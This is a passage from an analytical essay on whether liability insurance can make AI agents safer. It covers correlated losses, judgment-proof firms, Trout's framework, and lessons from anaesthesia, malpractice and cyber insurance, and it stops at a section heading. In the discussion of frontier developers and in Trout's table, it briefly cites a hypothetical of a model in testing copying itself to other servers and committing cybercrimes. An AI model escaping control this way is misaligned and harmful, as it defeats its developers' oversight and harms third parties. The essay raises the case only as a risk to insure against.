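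It is unclear how well this would work, because Harbor's description of its product is a plan rather than a record of results. A blocker can act only on the information it receives. If Anna's agent never recorded the spironolactone, the blocker would treat the request as an ordinary lisinopril renewal and allow it, unless it also read the conversation. The blocker could also delay safe renewals. If it wrongly held 1% of renewals, 10,000 patients a year would wait for tablets they needed.

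Fear of being sued may already discourage insurers from inspecting their clients. That fear could be stronger for a company in Harbor's position, because it would see many weaknesses and have the power to act on them. If Harbor's software let Anna's prescription through, her lawyers might well sue Harbor too.

### Correlated loss

An insurer's losses normally become more predictable as it takes on more clients, because the clients' individual losses tend to average out. This fails if many clients use the same model and one bad update harms all their patients. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, an abstract of a 2026 report led by AIUC, warns that dependence on a few model developers could cause such correlated losses.

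Suppose an insurer has n clients, each with a probability p of a loss in a given year, and let r be the correlation between any two clients' losses. If r is 0, one client's loss says nothing about another's. If r is 1, they always suffer losses together. Each client adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the total number of losses. Each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of clients adds a covariance of rp(1 − p). The total is:

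Variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

With 1,000 clients and a 1% chance of loss, the insurer expects 10 losses. If r is 0, the variance is 9.9 and the standard deviation is about 3, so the insurer will usually see between 4 and 16 losses. If r is only 0.05, the variance is about 504 and the standard deviation is about 22.

Insuring more clients does not solve the problem of correlated losses. With 10,000 clients, the insurer expects 100 losses. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is about 10, or a tenth of the expected number. With a correlation of 0.05, it is about 223, which is more than twice the expected number, as it was with 1,000 clients.

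Even a correlation of 0.05 can mean many quiet years and one disastrous one. An insurer with 1,000 clients might have about 8 losses a year in 99 years out of 100, and about 231 in the year of a bad update. The average is still 10 a year. At $400,000 per loss and a 60% loss ratio, the insurer collects about $6.7 million a year in premiums, and the bad year costs it about $93 million, or 14 years' premiums. After five years in business, it would have a 95% chance of never having seen such a year, so its results would look excellent.

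An insurer can limit this risk by counting how many of its clients use each model and refusing more once there are too many. AIUC recommends that financial institutions and authorities collect this kind of information, along with how long it takes to detect and reverse mistakes. Insurers can also buy reinsurance or lower their limits. Francis-Pike and colleagues write that insurers are likely to strengthen aggregation clauses, which let them treat related losses as one claim. Garfield.Law's insurer could do this. If one update injured 40 patients and the policy treated their injuries as a single claim with a $1 million limit, the insurer would pay at most an average of $25,000 per patient. The clause protects the insurer by leaving most of the loss with the company, or with its patients if the company cannot pay.

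Insurers may already carry much of this risk as silent AI cover. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) cites the AIUC report's finding that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in conventional policies. AIUC would benefit if insurers moved that risk into specialist cover, but researchers from universities, insurers and AI laboratories also contributed to the report. If the estimate is roughly right, an insurer that limits its exposure to one developer's model in its AI policies could still have far more exposure to that model through its cyber and errors and omissions policies.

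Agents that share tests or safeguards can also fail together. AIUC itself warns that relying on a few testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". If AIUC-1's testers overlooked a certain type of drug interaction, every certified prescribing agent might have the same unnoticed fault. A bad update to a blocker like Harbor's could let dangerous prescriptions through at all its clients on the same day.

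### Do test results predict claims?

Nobody has publicly shown that an agent's test scores predict its insurance claims. Proeve says he has not seen anyone demonstrate every step linking a measurement of the AI to the frequency and cost of losses across many policies. He quotes a June 2026 report in which Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, concluded that current evaluation methods "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose".

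The specialist market is too small to settle soon whether test results predict claims. Suppose an insurer covers ten agents as busy as the telehealth company's. Five did well in tests and cause an average of 1.5 claims a year each, while the five that did badly cause 2.5. The insurer should expect 7.5 claims a year from the first group and 12.5 from the second. The difference of 5 is barely larger than its standard deviation of about 4.5, so chance could easily hide or reverse it. With 50 agents split the same way, the difference would be 25 and the standard deviation 10, which would be fairly convincing after a single year.

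The delay before patients sue makes an AI agent harder to underwrite. A claim filed in 2029 over a 2026 agent is weak evidence of how safe the 2029 agent is. The insurer could still use the claim to judge whether the 2026 test worked, but only if it had kept the agent's score and testers still used a similar method.

Cyber insurance data probably won't help much. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Erin Kenneally studied 357 publicly reported AI incidents and found that no standard cyber precaution would have applied in 329 of them. Patching software and checking identities do not stop an authorised agent from making a bad decision. That reason matters more than the exact share, because Kenneally's company sells evidence to underwriters and publicly reported incidents are not a random sample of insured losses.

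Insurers could get evidence much sooner from errors that never become claims. In the pricing example, the agent makes 50 serious errors a year but causes only two claims, so an insurer that learned about all the errors would have 25 times as many cases to compare with the test scores. AIUC has proposed that financial institutions classify AI incidents and near misses the same way, which would let insurers combine reports from many companies. But Proeve notes that policyholders resist sharing internal data because they worry an insurer might use it against them in a dispute over cover.

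## When should insurance make AI safer, in theory?

Insurance might make an AI agent more dangerous even if the insurer could measure its risk perfectly, because a company that doesn't pay for its mistakes has less reason to prevent them. Economists have worked out in some detail when this moral hazard outweighs the insurer's demands for safety. In *On Liability and Insurance*, Shavell (1982) compared insurers that know how their customers behave with insurers that don't, and most later arguments depend on that difference.

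### How much care liability produces

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the standard model. A company spends x on care. The probability of an accident is p(x), which falls as x rises, and an accident causes harm h. Society wants the total of care and expected harm to be as small as possible:

Total cost = x + p(x)h

Under strict liability the company pays h after every accident, so it bears this entire total. It keeps spending on care until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm, which is also the best stopping point for society.

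Under negligence, the company pays only if it took less care than the courts require. If the courts set the standard correctly, the company meets it and takes the same care as under strict liability. But it pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it does too much of the risky activity. A telehealth company might run its agent carefully and still offer it to patients for whom the risk outweighs the benefit, because it wouldn't have to compensate them for injuries that happen despite its care.

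All of this assumes that victims sue, that courts decide correctly and that the company can pay.

### A firm that cannot pay for the harm it may cause

Suppose a firm has $10 million in assets and a 2% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm, for which it would be strictly liable. A precaution costing $400,000 a year would cut the chance to 1%. Expected harm would fall from $2 million to $1 million a year, so the precaution would be worth its cost to society. But the firm can lose only its $10 million. Its own expected loss would fall by only $100,000, from $200,000 to $100,000, so it would decline the precaution. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof, because it has too few assets to pay a judgment in full.

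Now suppose the firm insures the whole $100 million with an insurer that charges exactly the loss it expects. If the insurer checks for the precaution, it charges $2 million without it and $1 million with it, so the firm saves $1 million in premiums by spending $400,000. If the insurer can't check, it charges $2 million either way.

| Arrangement | Firm's yearly cost without the precaution | Firm's yearly cost with the precaution | Does the firm take it? |
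|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $200,000 | $500,000 | No |
| Full cover, priced by observed care | $2 million | $1.4 million | Yes |
| Full cover, flat premium | $2 million | $2.4 million | No |

The flat premium gives a firm less reason to take precautions than it would have with no insurance. Suppose the precaution cost only $50,000. The uninsured firm would take it to save $100,000, but the firm with flat-rate cover would save nothing and might stop taking it.

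Insurance can therefore improve on liability here only for precautions that cost between $100,000 and $1 million. The firm would take cheaper precautions anyway, and more expensive ones cost more than the harm they prevent. If the firm had $100 million in assets, it would already have reason to take every worthwhile precaution, so insurance could not make it more careful and might make it less so.

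The firm would not buy full cover by choice. Even at the careful firm's premium, cover and the precaution together cost $1.4 million a year, seven times the $200,000 it expects to lose without either. Nine-tenths of the premium would pay for harm that victims would otherwise bear. Shavell, in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, makes the same point about a person who has $20,000 and a 10% chance of owing $100,000. Full cover would cost him $10,000, and 80% of that would insure losses he could never pay. A cautious owner might pay something extra for certainty, but probably not this much, so somebody else, such as a customer or a licensing authority, has to require full cover.

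Full cover also affects whether the firm stays open. If it earns $1.2 million a year before these costs, it makes a profit uninsured but a loss once it has to pay $1.4 million. Closing is the right result if those earnings reflect the firm's full value to society. A flat premium of $2 million would close this firm too, but also one earning $1.6 million, which could operate safely enough to justify its costs.

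### When the insurer cannot see the care

An insurer that can't observe care can leave the policyholder with part of the loss. In one of Shavell's examples, a $1,000 precaution cuts the chance of a $100,000 liability from 10% to 7%. A person with full cover would not take it. With only $60,000 of cover, he would have to pay the other $40,000, so the precaution saves him 3% of $40,000, or $1,200, on average, and he takes it. The insurer can then charge $4,200 for the smaller policy, compared with $10,000 for the full one.

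This doesn't work for the judgment-proof firm, which has only $10 million. The precaution cuts its risk by one percentage point, so spending $400,000 on it would make sense only if the firm bore at least $40 million of the loss.

The insurer could also check after an accident and refuse to pay if the firm had skipped the precaution. Shavell notes that this works as well as checking in advance, but his argument is about people who can pay. Suppose the judgment-proof firm pays the careful firm's premium of $1 million and secretly skips the precaution. It has a 2% chance of losing its $10 million, so its total expected cost is $1.2 million, less than the $1.4 million it would pay if it were honest. The threat of a refused claim therefore doesn't deter the firm, and if the accident happens, the victims share $10 million. An insurer of small AI companies therefore needs to inspect them before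 an accident.

Danzon (1985), in *Liability and Liability Insurance for Medical Malpractice*, observed that doctors typically have virtually complete cover. The simple theory predicts instead that they would pay a share of each loss, or that careful doctors would need no insurance against negligence claims. She explains that courts make mistakes about what counts as negligent, so even careful doctors want cover and a legal defence. If doctors paid part of each award, the insurer would have less to gain from defending them well. Full cover may therefore be sensible for doctors, but malpractice insurers must then rely on other ways to encourage care.

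### Regulation or damage control

Ben-Shahar and Logue's *Outsourcing Regulation* is the best-known argument for insurers as regulators. Once a policyholder has paid the premium, the insurer keeps whatever it saves by preventing losses. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can also require policyholders to take it, lower its premiums and attract customers. Ben-Shahar and Logue accept that insurers' interests sometimes differ from society's.

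A shorter version of the paper, written for the Cato Institute, explains one advantage of prices over rules. A government agency usually has to decide whether everyone must take a precaution, while an insurer can offer a discount equal to the expected saving and let each customer choose. If a safeguard saves $1 million in expected harm, a clinic that can install it for $400,000 will rightly do so, and a clinic that would have to rebuild its records system for $1.2 million will rightly decline.

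Insurers may also pay for safety measures that benefit several customers at once. One example is a hidden tracking device for stolen cars. It also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars, but the buyer gains nothing from that, so too few people buy one. An insurer that covers many of those cars has a reason to offer a discount, often 20%, to owners who install the device. Likewise, a telehealth company that discovers a missed drug interaction gains little by telling its competitors, but an insurer that covers all of them would want them to know.

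The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz think that hopes for this kind of regulation are far too high. In their view, insurance makes policyholders less careful, and most of what insurers do only recovers some of that lost care, which they call damage control. In the example, if flat-rate cover leads the firm to drop its $50,000 precaution and the insurer then makes it a condition of the policy, the insurer has only restored the care the firm would have taken uninsured. Making the firm take the $400,000 precaution would improve on that level of care. Abraham and Schwarcz also argue, as Trout reports, that a deductible is an absence of insurance, not a tool insurers use to improve care. Trout replies that even a small deductible can change behaviour by more than its size suggests.

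The disagreement is partly about how often firms have too little reason to be careful before they buy insurance. Trout's 2025 framework starts with this question. Existing distortions, such as judgment-proofness, set an upper limit on what insurance could achieve. How much of that it achieves depends on the policyholder, the kind of risk, the kind of insurer and the structure of the insurance market.

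### What the insurer has to be able to do

The judgment-proof firm will take the $400,000 precaution only if the insurer can observe how careful the firm is, knows that the precaution works and reflects it in the premium. The insurer also has to bear enough of the loss to want to prevent it, and keep the customer when a rival insurer asks for less. A clinical agent and a frontier AI developer (a company that builds the most capable general models) differ on nearly all of these conditions.

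An insurer can observe a clinical agent quite well, because it can read the agent's logs and test it on simulated patients. It can't observe a doctor alone with a patient as closely. Frontier developers are harder to observe because some of the danger arises before anything goes on sale. In one of Trout's examples of a catastrophe, a model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes. An insurer that tested only released products would miss it. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) points out that testing a live AI system under stress is much cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear power station. Such tests help an insurer measure the model, but it learns little from them about how carefully the developer handles unreleased models.

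Clinical insurers also have a better idea of which precautions work. Pharmacists know which drugs interact dangerously, and sending a doubtful case to a doctor is a familiar precaution. AI researchers, by contrast, disagree about whether improving today's methods will control much more capable models. An insurer might then require whatever is easiest to check, such as a written policy, without knowing whether it prevents accidents. Trout believes insurers can price dangers they know about even when the probabilities are very uncertain, but not dangers that nobody has thought of.

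Insurers could price the risk of a clinical agent, since a rule such as referring every patient with a new medicine to a clinician has a measurable effect on errors. But malpractice insurers might price agents as crudely as they price doctors, and so not reward a company for being careful. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity, doubt that insurers will price AI in a way that encourages developers to reduce risk. Trout answers that even a crude premium rises with the scale of deployment and so discourages developers from deploying too much too soon. He is probably right about scale, but such a premium gives a developer no reason to choose the safer of two models that it could deploy equally widely.

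The insurer's share of the loss matters because most policies have limits far below the worst case. Suppose the judgment-proof firm's policy pays only $5 million of the $100 million. The precaution saves the insurer 1% of $5 million, or $50,000, which is the largest discount it can afford to offer. The firm saves another $100,000 because its own assets are safer. The total of $150,000 is well short of the precaution's $400,000 cost. The limit would have to reach $30 million for the precaution to pay for itself. A typical claim over one patient's injury fits within a malpractice limit, so the insurer has a good reason to prevent it. A faulty update that injures hundreds of patients may not fit, and a disaster caused by a frontier model almost certainly would not.

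Even with full cover, the insurer pays for liability rather than harm, so it can save money by defeating claims as well as by preventing accidents. If $200,000 of legal work a year halved the victims' chance of winning, it would save the insurer as much in payouts as the $400,000 precaution, at half the price, but prevent no accidents. Trout describes something close to this in cyber insurance, where lawyers supplied by insurers have sometimes stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. He thinks disclosure rules and strict liability would reduce the gains from such tactics.

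Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that competition can reward careful insurers, but it can also punish them. If a rival offers the judgment-proof firm full cover for $1 million a year without requiring the precaution, the firm saves $400,000 a year by switching. The rival should be charging $2 million, but it has an 82% chance of going ten years without a claim, so its underwriters may have collected their bonuses and left before anyone discovers the mistake.

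A clinical agent that causes two claims a year would expose a careless insurer sooner, though patients' delays in suing would slow this. Rivals may copy an insurer's safety research without paying for it, so a dominant insurer has more reason to invest. Avant, which insures over half of Australia's doctors, would keep much of the benefit of research into safer agents. Frontier AI has few developers, so one insurer could cover most of them. But the largest developers can insure themselves through captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they are supposed to restrain.

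### Why Trout expects most from catastrophes

Trout classifies accidents by their size and by whether the victim is a customer. His AI examples are roughly these:

| | Victim is a customer | Victim is a third party |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user follows faulty advice and suffers a minor harm | A model reproduces someone's copyrighted work |
| Rare, above $100 million | A coding agent introduces a bug that shuts down a client's main platform | A model escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes |

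Trout expects insurance to help most with rare, very large accidents that injure third parties. Customers can punish a company for an unsafe product by leaving, which encourages care even without liability, but third parties have no purchases to withdraw. A company also learns about its risks from frequent accidents, whereas managers can ignore the risk of a rare one for years, especially if they expect to be in another job when it happens. An insurer with a lot of money at stake has to think about the accident in advance. Insurance insiders told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get much more attention than others.

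Anna was a customer of the telehealth company, so Trout's framework would suggest that insurance adds less in her case than in a catastrophe. That may underestimate what insurance can do in medicine. Patients can see whether an agent is quick and polite, but not how often it misses a drug interaction, and Trout himself notes that care tends to be worse when buyers can't judge safety. An insurer that inspects agents could judge some of this for them.

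Trout concluded that judgment-proofness is not the main problem for the biggest AI developers. He estimates that no company can buy much more than $20 billion of liability cover. When he wrote in 2025, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, so they could pay a $20 billion judgment without insurance, although some of the startups could not.

He sees other reasons why developers might take too little care:

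- They are racing for a market that they expect to be enormous, and safety research against rare disasters does little to win customers.
- A developer pays for its own safety research, but competitors can use the results.
- One developer's disaster could ruin the reputation of the whole industry, so each benefits from the others' caution.
- Founders of startups tend to be overconfident, and the most overconfident may move fastest.
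- Governments may rescue an important industry or compensate its victims, which economists call charity hazard.

Financial pressure can make a startup's owners more careful or less. The $10 million firm might also expect $50 million in future profits, which its owners would lose in a bankruptcy. Halving the risk would then be worth 1% of $60 million, or $600,000, so they would take the $400,000 precaution. But owners who expect to run out of money next year have little future profit to protect, and may spend the $400,000 on attracting investors instead. Trout draws here on work by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, and suspects that many AI startups fear falling behind more than being sued.

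Trout's weakest argument for playing down judgment-proofness is his guess that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. If he is right, a premium may not change their behaviour much either. He accepts that accurate premiums alone would leave the pressure to race unchanged. His case therefore depends on what insurers do besides charging premiums: inspecting, setting minimum safeguards, paying for research and refusing cover. An insurer would need the expertise and bargaining power to do all of this at the world's leading AI laboratories.

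Trout says that his employer, AIUC, did not fund the research, and his conclusions don't obviously favor its current business. He thinks insurance has the least potential to make AI safer when it covers small and medium accidents that harm customers, which he says are what the new AI policies cover. He also thinks the case for government intervention there is weak.

### Why ordinary insurers avoid this risk

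Insurers usually enter a new market by selling policies with low limits and learning from the claims. That approach fails for catastrophes, because the first claim may be ruinous. Existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, according to Trout, so they don't cover many of the disasters that AI experts worry about.

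Insurance against a catastrophe is expensive even when it is priced correctly. A $5 billion policy with a 1% chance of a total loss each year has an expected annual loss of $50 million. But the insurer has to have the full $5 billion available in case the accident happens, and it can't spread one huge risk across thousands of similar customers. If investors want an extra 4% a year for putting that money at risk, the premium rises by $200 million to about $250 million, five times the expected loss. A developer that thinks a disaster is unlikely will see this as a very bad deal.

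Regulation makes insurers more cautious, but it may not cover very rare accidents. European insurers must hold enough capital to have a 99.5% chance of surviving the next year's foreseeable losses, which means withstanding roughly all but the worst year in 200. Trout thinks such rules make insurers study disasters that other companies ignore. An accident expected once in 1,000 years could, on its own, fall outside that test. An insurer might then cover it without holding the capital to pay, and become judgment-proof itself.

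In theory, then, insurers could do the most to prevent the accidents they least want to cover, and developers have little reason to buy that cover at the price insurers would need to charge. Trout thinks only compulsory insurance or a mutual formed by the developers is likely to overcome these problems.

### Harms that nobody can claim for

An insurer has no financial reason to prevent harm that will never lead to a claim. The telehealth agent in the earlier pricing example makes 50 serious errors a year but causes only two claims, which cost the insurer $800,000. If each error injured a patient and did $400,000 of harm, the total harm would be $20 million. A $2 million precaution that prevented half the injuries would be worthwhile because it would avoid $10 million of harm, but it would save the insurer only $400,000.

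In principle, courts could correct this by awarding more to the few who sue. Shavell shows that if only a fraction of injurers pay, damages should equal the harm divided by that fraction. Each of the two successful patients would then receive $10 million, or 25 times her loss. Courts generally don't do this, and they may also undervalue deaths. If the award needed to encourage proper care is $5 million, as in one of Shavell's illustrations, and courts award $1 million, the insurer will value preventing a death at a fifth of what it should.

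Other victims know they were harmed but have no legal case. If a careful company's agent still injures Anna, she may lose under negligence law, and her injury then affects the premium only through the cost of defending the claim. Harm can also arise when many companies' agents interact, for example by all reacting to the same false information. Trout doubts that developers would be liable for much of this harm, because victims could not prove whose agent caused it. Insurance also cannot restrain someone who uses AI to attack people deliberately, because nobody can insure their own intentional crimes.

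The largest disasters would exceed what any insurer could pay. Taxpayers or victims bear the cost beyond the policy limit and the developer's assets, and the premium does not reflect that cost. Human extinction is the extreme case, because there would be no claimants, courts or insurers left. Trout accepts that nobody can insure against it, but argues that preventing smaller catastrophes should also make extinction less likely if the two have similar causes. Whether it does depends on which precautions insurers choose. Tighter limits on what a model can access might help with both, while a faster way to restore hacked computers would cut insured losses without making extinction less likely.

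## Did insurers make earlier risky activities safer?

In theory, insurers should prevent more harm than moral hazard causes under certain conditions, but only their record can show whether they do. That record is most encouraging in anaesthesia, where serious accidents and premiums both fell sharply in the 1980s. Cyber insurance, the case that most resembles AI, has the least encouraging record.

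### Anaesthesia in the 1980s

In the early 1980s, anaesthetists made up 3% of the doctors at Harvard's nine teaching hospitals but accounted for over 12% of malpractice payouts, according to *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* (Eichhorn, 2020). In a typical disaster, a breathing tube went into the gullet instead of the windpipe, or came loose from the ventilator, and nobody noticed until the patient had gone without oxygen for several minutes.

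The hospitals' own malpractice insurer began asking whether such accidents were preventable. In response, a committee of anaesthetists studied past claims and incidents (Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues, 1987, *Standards for Patient Monitoring During Anesthesia at Harvard Medical School*). The committee concluded that closer monitoring would help a great deal, and in 1985 it wrote mandatory rules. An anaesthetist had to stay in the room throughout the operation, measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and monitor breathing and circulation continuously. Ventilators needed a device to detect a disconnected tube. The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) adopted similar national standards in October 1986.

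Insurers then gave doctors reasons to comply. *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990) reports that some insurers offered discounts to anaesthetists who followed the ASA standards. A California insurer was adding the standards to its policy by endorsement, according to *CA Insurer Notes Fewer Claims, Lower Premiums* in the APSF Newsletter. The law also gave doctors a reason to comply, because one who deliberately ignored the standards and injured a patient could expect to lose in court.

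Pierce (1989), in *Anesthesiologists' Malpractice Premiums Declining*, collected figures from three insurers:

- A Massachusetts insurer received 27 major claims over lack of oxygen in the 18 months to the end of 1986, and none in 1988.
- At St. Paul, a national insurer, anaesthesia accounted for 3.6% of the cost of malpractice claims, compared with about 11% in a national study from the 1970s. Its share of the number of claims was the same in both, at about 3.5%, so the injuries had probably become less severe.
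- Harvard's insurer had charged anaesthetists five times its lowest rate for doctors. It cut this to three times.

The ratio of anaesthetists' premiums to other doctors' premiums at Harvard is better evidence than the premiums themselves, because it removes changes that applied to every specialty. Harvard's anaesthetists paid 33% less in 1989 than in 1988, but Holzer (1989), in *Risk Manager Notes Improvement in Anesthesia Losses*, explains that this included a cut for all specialties.

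It is harder to show that monitoring caused the improvement. *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, a review by Islam and Auerbach, discusses Eichhorn's study of about a million operations at the Harvard hospitals between 1976 and 1988. The study found 11 major accidents caused solely by anaesthesia, only one of which happened after the standards took effect. That difference was not statistically significant. If about 28% of the operations came after the change, as Pierce's figures suggest, and the standards had no effect, there would be a 14% chance that at most one of the 11 accidents fell in the later period.

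A randomised trial of pulse oximetry, which measures oxygen in the blood with a clip on the finger, also found no benefit among 20,802 surgical patients. Doctors who had the device detected more episodes of low oxygen, but their patients had as many complications and deaths as the others. The trial was far too small to settle the question, because at the Harvard accident rate, that many patients would have about 0.2 major accidents in total.

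Other changes may explain much of the improvement. Islam and Auerbach cite estimates that general anaesthesia killed about 5,000 Americans a year in the 1970s and half as many in the 1980s. The lower estimate dates from 1985, before the ASA adopted its standards, so anaesthesia was probably becoming safer already. Pierce lists better training and more capable practitioners among the possible reasons, and others cite safer drugs. Holzer, who worked for Harvard's insurance programme, credited the profession's safety work but admitted he had no scientific analysis to support this.

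The standards probably helped, because the accidents that disappeared were the kind they were designed to prevent. The insurer asked the question, supplied the claims files and later lowered its premiums, while the anaesthetists wrote the rules. Harvard's insurer was in-house, and Trout would not expect an in-house insurer to do much for safety. But it covered nine hospitals that could learn from each other's accidents, so it was closer to a mutual than to a single company's captive.

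The ASA extended the method to the whole country through its Closed Claims Project, which collects insurers' files on finished malpractice cases. Sixteen insurers were contributing as of 2017, according to OpenAnesthesia's *ASA Closed Claims Brain Injury*. One analysis of 1,175 claims concluded that pulse oximetry combined with a monitor for exhaled carbon dioxide could be expected to prevent injuries. These files show how accidents happen but not how often, because they leave out operations that went well and injuries that nobody sued over.

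Harvard's insurer later paid anaesthetists an incentive to train on simulated emergencies. According to PSQH's *CRICO's Patient Safety Leadership*, the idea came from the heads of the anaesthesia departments, who had taken the course themselves.

### Do malpractice premiums follow a doctor's record?

Anaesthetists earned lower premiums as a group, but an individual doctor has much less chance of doing so. In Danzon's *Why Are Malpractice Premiums So High — or So Low?* (1980), state, specialty and amount of cover together explained about 60% of the variation in the premiums studied. Insurers do look at individual records, and ProAssurance's *How Do Insurance Companies Determine Your Premium* lists past claims among the factors, but a doctor's record is a poor guide to how careful they are.

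Rolph (1991), in *Merit Rating for Physicians' Malpractice Premiums*, used data from an insurer that covered about 70% of New Jersey's doctors. Some doctors were much more prone to paid claims than others, but past claims identified them only moderately well because claims are rare. If a careful doctor has one paid claim every 20 years on average and a careless one has one every 10 years, then after five years 78% of the careful doctors and 61% of the careless ones will have no claims. An insurer that raised premiums after one claim would miss most of the careless doctors and penalise 22% of the careful ones. *Should Medical Professional Liability Insurance Be Experience Rated* (1990), a study of four years of paid claims in New York, found that basing premiums on past claims would impose large penalties and charge different premiums to doctors with identical risks.

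An AI agent would build a claims record much faster. The telehealth agent in the earlier pricing example causes two claims a year, as many as the careful doctor has in a 40-year career. An insurer could price a busy agent on its own claims within a few years, if the company didn't keep replacing the model.

### Does the threat of lawsuits improve care?

*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) found little evidence that patients do better where doctors face a higher risk of being sued, as would be expected if malpractice law made doctors more careful. Most of the 37 studies it reviewed detected no link between liability risk and the quality of care. The review found no evidence of a link with avoidable hospital admissions or readmissions. Of 12 studies that used measures such as patient satisfaction and safety indicators, 7 found no link and 5 found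 a significant link in some of their analyses.

*Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial published alongside the review, objected that the review pooled very different kinds of studies. Some looked at subtle changes in state law, which doctors often don't know about, while others looked at claims or premiums. Pooling them may have hidden a real effect.

The clinical standard the law sets may affect care more than the damages it makes doctors pay. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) found some evidence that care improved when states began to hold doctors to a higher standard. It also found that caps on damages for pain and suffering did not make care measurably worse. This fits the anaesthesia case, in which doctors received precise instructions as well as a financial reason to follow them.

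Nearly all the doctors in these studies were insured, so the studies test liability and insurance together and cannot show whether uninsured doctors would have been more careful. They suggest that malpractice insurers have had only a weak incentive for safety to pass on to policyholders. One study that Baker and Swedloff cite found that hospitals bear only 22% of the cost of the injuries they cause, so neither hospitals nor their insurers gain much by preventing them.

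Baker later took a more favourable view. In *How Liability Insurers Protect Patients and Improve Safety*, Baker and Silver argue that medical liability insurers helped bring about the modern patient safety movement, partly by giving people access to information about medical injuries. Harvard's insurance group held closed files on 30% of American malpractice cases by 2013. An insurer can make medicine safer by sharing such files, even if doctors learn nothing from the prices it charges.

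### Lawyers and police forces

Insurers appear to intervene more in law firms than in medical practices. Baker and Swedloff describe insurers that run hotlines, teach courses and audit a firm's management. Some insurers consider whether the firm has a general counsel, checks for conflicts of interest and screens new clients. Many policies exclude work in which a lawyer has a business interest in the client's affairs, even when professional rules allow it.

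The largest mutual for American law firms does some of this without pricing by risk. It charged a flat rate per lawyer for a given policy size, but declined to renew 20 firms' policies between 1992 and 2011. Losing cover is a much stronger threat than a higher premium, and a mutual's members have a reason to support non-renewal because they pay for each other's mistakes.

Nobody had measured whether any of this reduced malpractice when Baker and Swedloff wrote. They thought lawyers might ignore the advice, especially partners who bring in too much business for anyone to challenge them. Large firms might also have already taken the obvious precautions. Some critics worry that lawyers who leave ethical decisions to a risk committee will stop thinking about them.

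Insurers have considerable power over some American police forces. The largest cities mostly pay claims themselves, but smaller towns usually buy liability insurance or join a pool with other towns. John Rappaport, a law professor, interviewed people in insurance and policing for *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (2017). He describes insurers that write model policies on the use of force, train officers, inspect departments and sometimes press a town to deal with a problem officer. Maywood, California, disbanded its police force in 2010 after losing its insurance, largely because of claims against the police.

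Rappaport's evidence shows that insurers can change how a police department works, but it doesn't show how many injuries they prevent. An insurer could save money without preventing any, by teaching officers to write reports that hold up better in court. Closing a force doesn't necessarily make residents safer either, because that depends on who polices the town afterwards.

### What went wrong with cyber insurance

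In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would use claims to learn which safeguards worked, offer discounts to companies that used them, and update their requirements every year. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that the market grew but the rest of the plan failed.

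Insurers began with poor data on cyberattacks. American states required companies to report thefts of personal information, but not most other attacks, and companies kept quiet to protect their reputations. Attackers also changed their methods, so insurers could learn little about new claims from old ones. A surge of ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020. Premiums doubled or tripled for many policyholders.

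Insurers also found it hard to tell which companies were secure. They relied on questionnaires, which a company could answer truthfully even if it had set up its encryption badly or forgotten to protect some old accounts. Because they couldn't measure security well, most insurers based premiums on a company's revenue and industry. A company that spent $1 million on better security might therefore pay the same premium as before.

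Competition discouraged insurers from examining clients more closely, because an insurer that insisted on a week of technical tests could lose business to one that only sent a questionnaire. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, report that brokers and clients pressed insurers to keep assessments light, and that many insurers kept using questionnaires to avoid annoying their customers.

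The most troubling finding concerns what happens after an attack. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, studied the lawyers who manage companies' responses. The process often works like this:

1. The company calls a hotline and chooses lawyers and technical investigators from a list in its insurance policy, as Böhme (2023), in *Lessons Lost*, describes.
2. The lawyers direct the investigators, in the hope that a court will treat the findings as confidential legal advice.
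3. The lawyers limit what the investigators write down. The Stack quotes the study's finding that lawyers often tell them to leave out phrases such as "these are the best practices in information security".
4. The insurer pays for the investigation but may never learn which safeguards were missing or failed.

In 2019, a hacker took the data of 100 million customers of the bank Capital One. A federal court later ordered the bank to give its investigators' report to the people suing it. According to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022), lawyers responded by restricting written reports and recommendations even further. Each company may have been wise to protect itself this way, but together they deprived insurers of the evidence that was supposed to improve everyone's security.

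A company whose AI agent injures a patient would have the same reason to avoid writing a frank report. The advice that doctors delete their AI scribes' recordings already reflects similar caution.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be at least as hard to insure, because companies don't have to report most AI failures, experts disagree about which safeguards work, and one faulty model could harm many policyholders at once. They make an exception for self-driving cars because crashes are frequent and hard to hide, so insurers can model the risk reliably. So their argument depends on how visible an agent's mistakes are. A missed drug interaction is much easier to overlook than a crash, although the agent's logs may record it.

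### Have cyber insurers improved since 2020?

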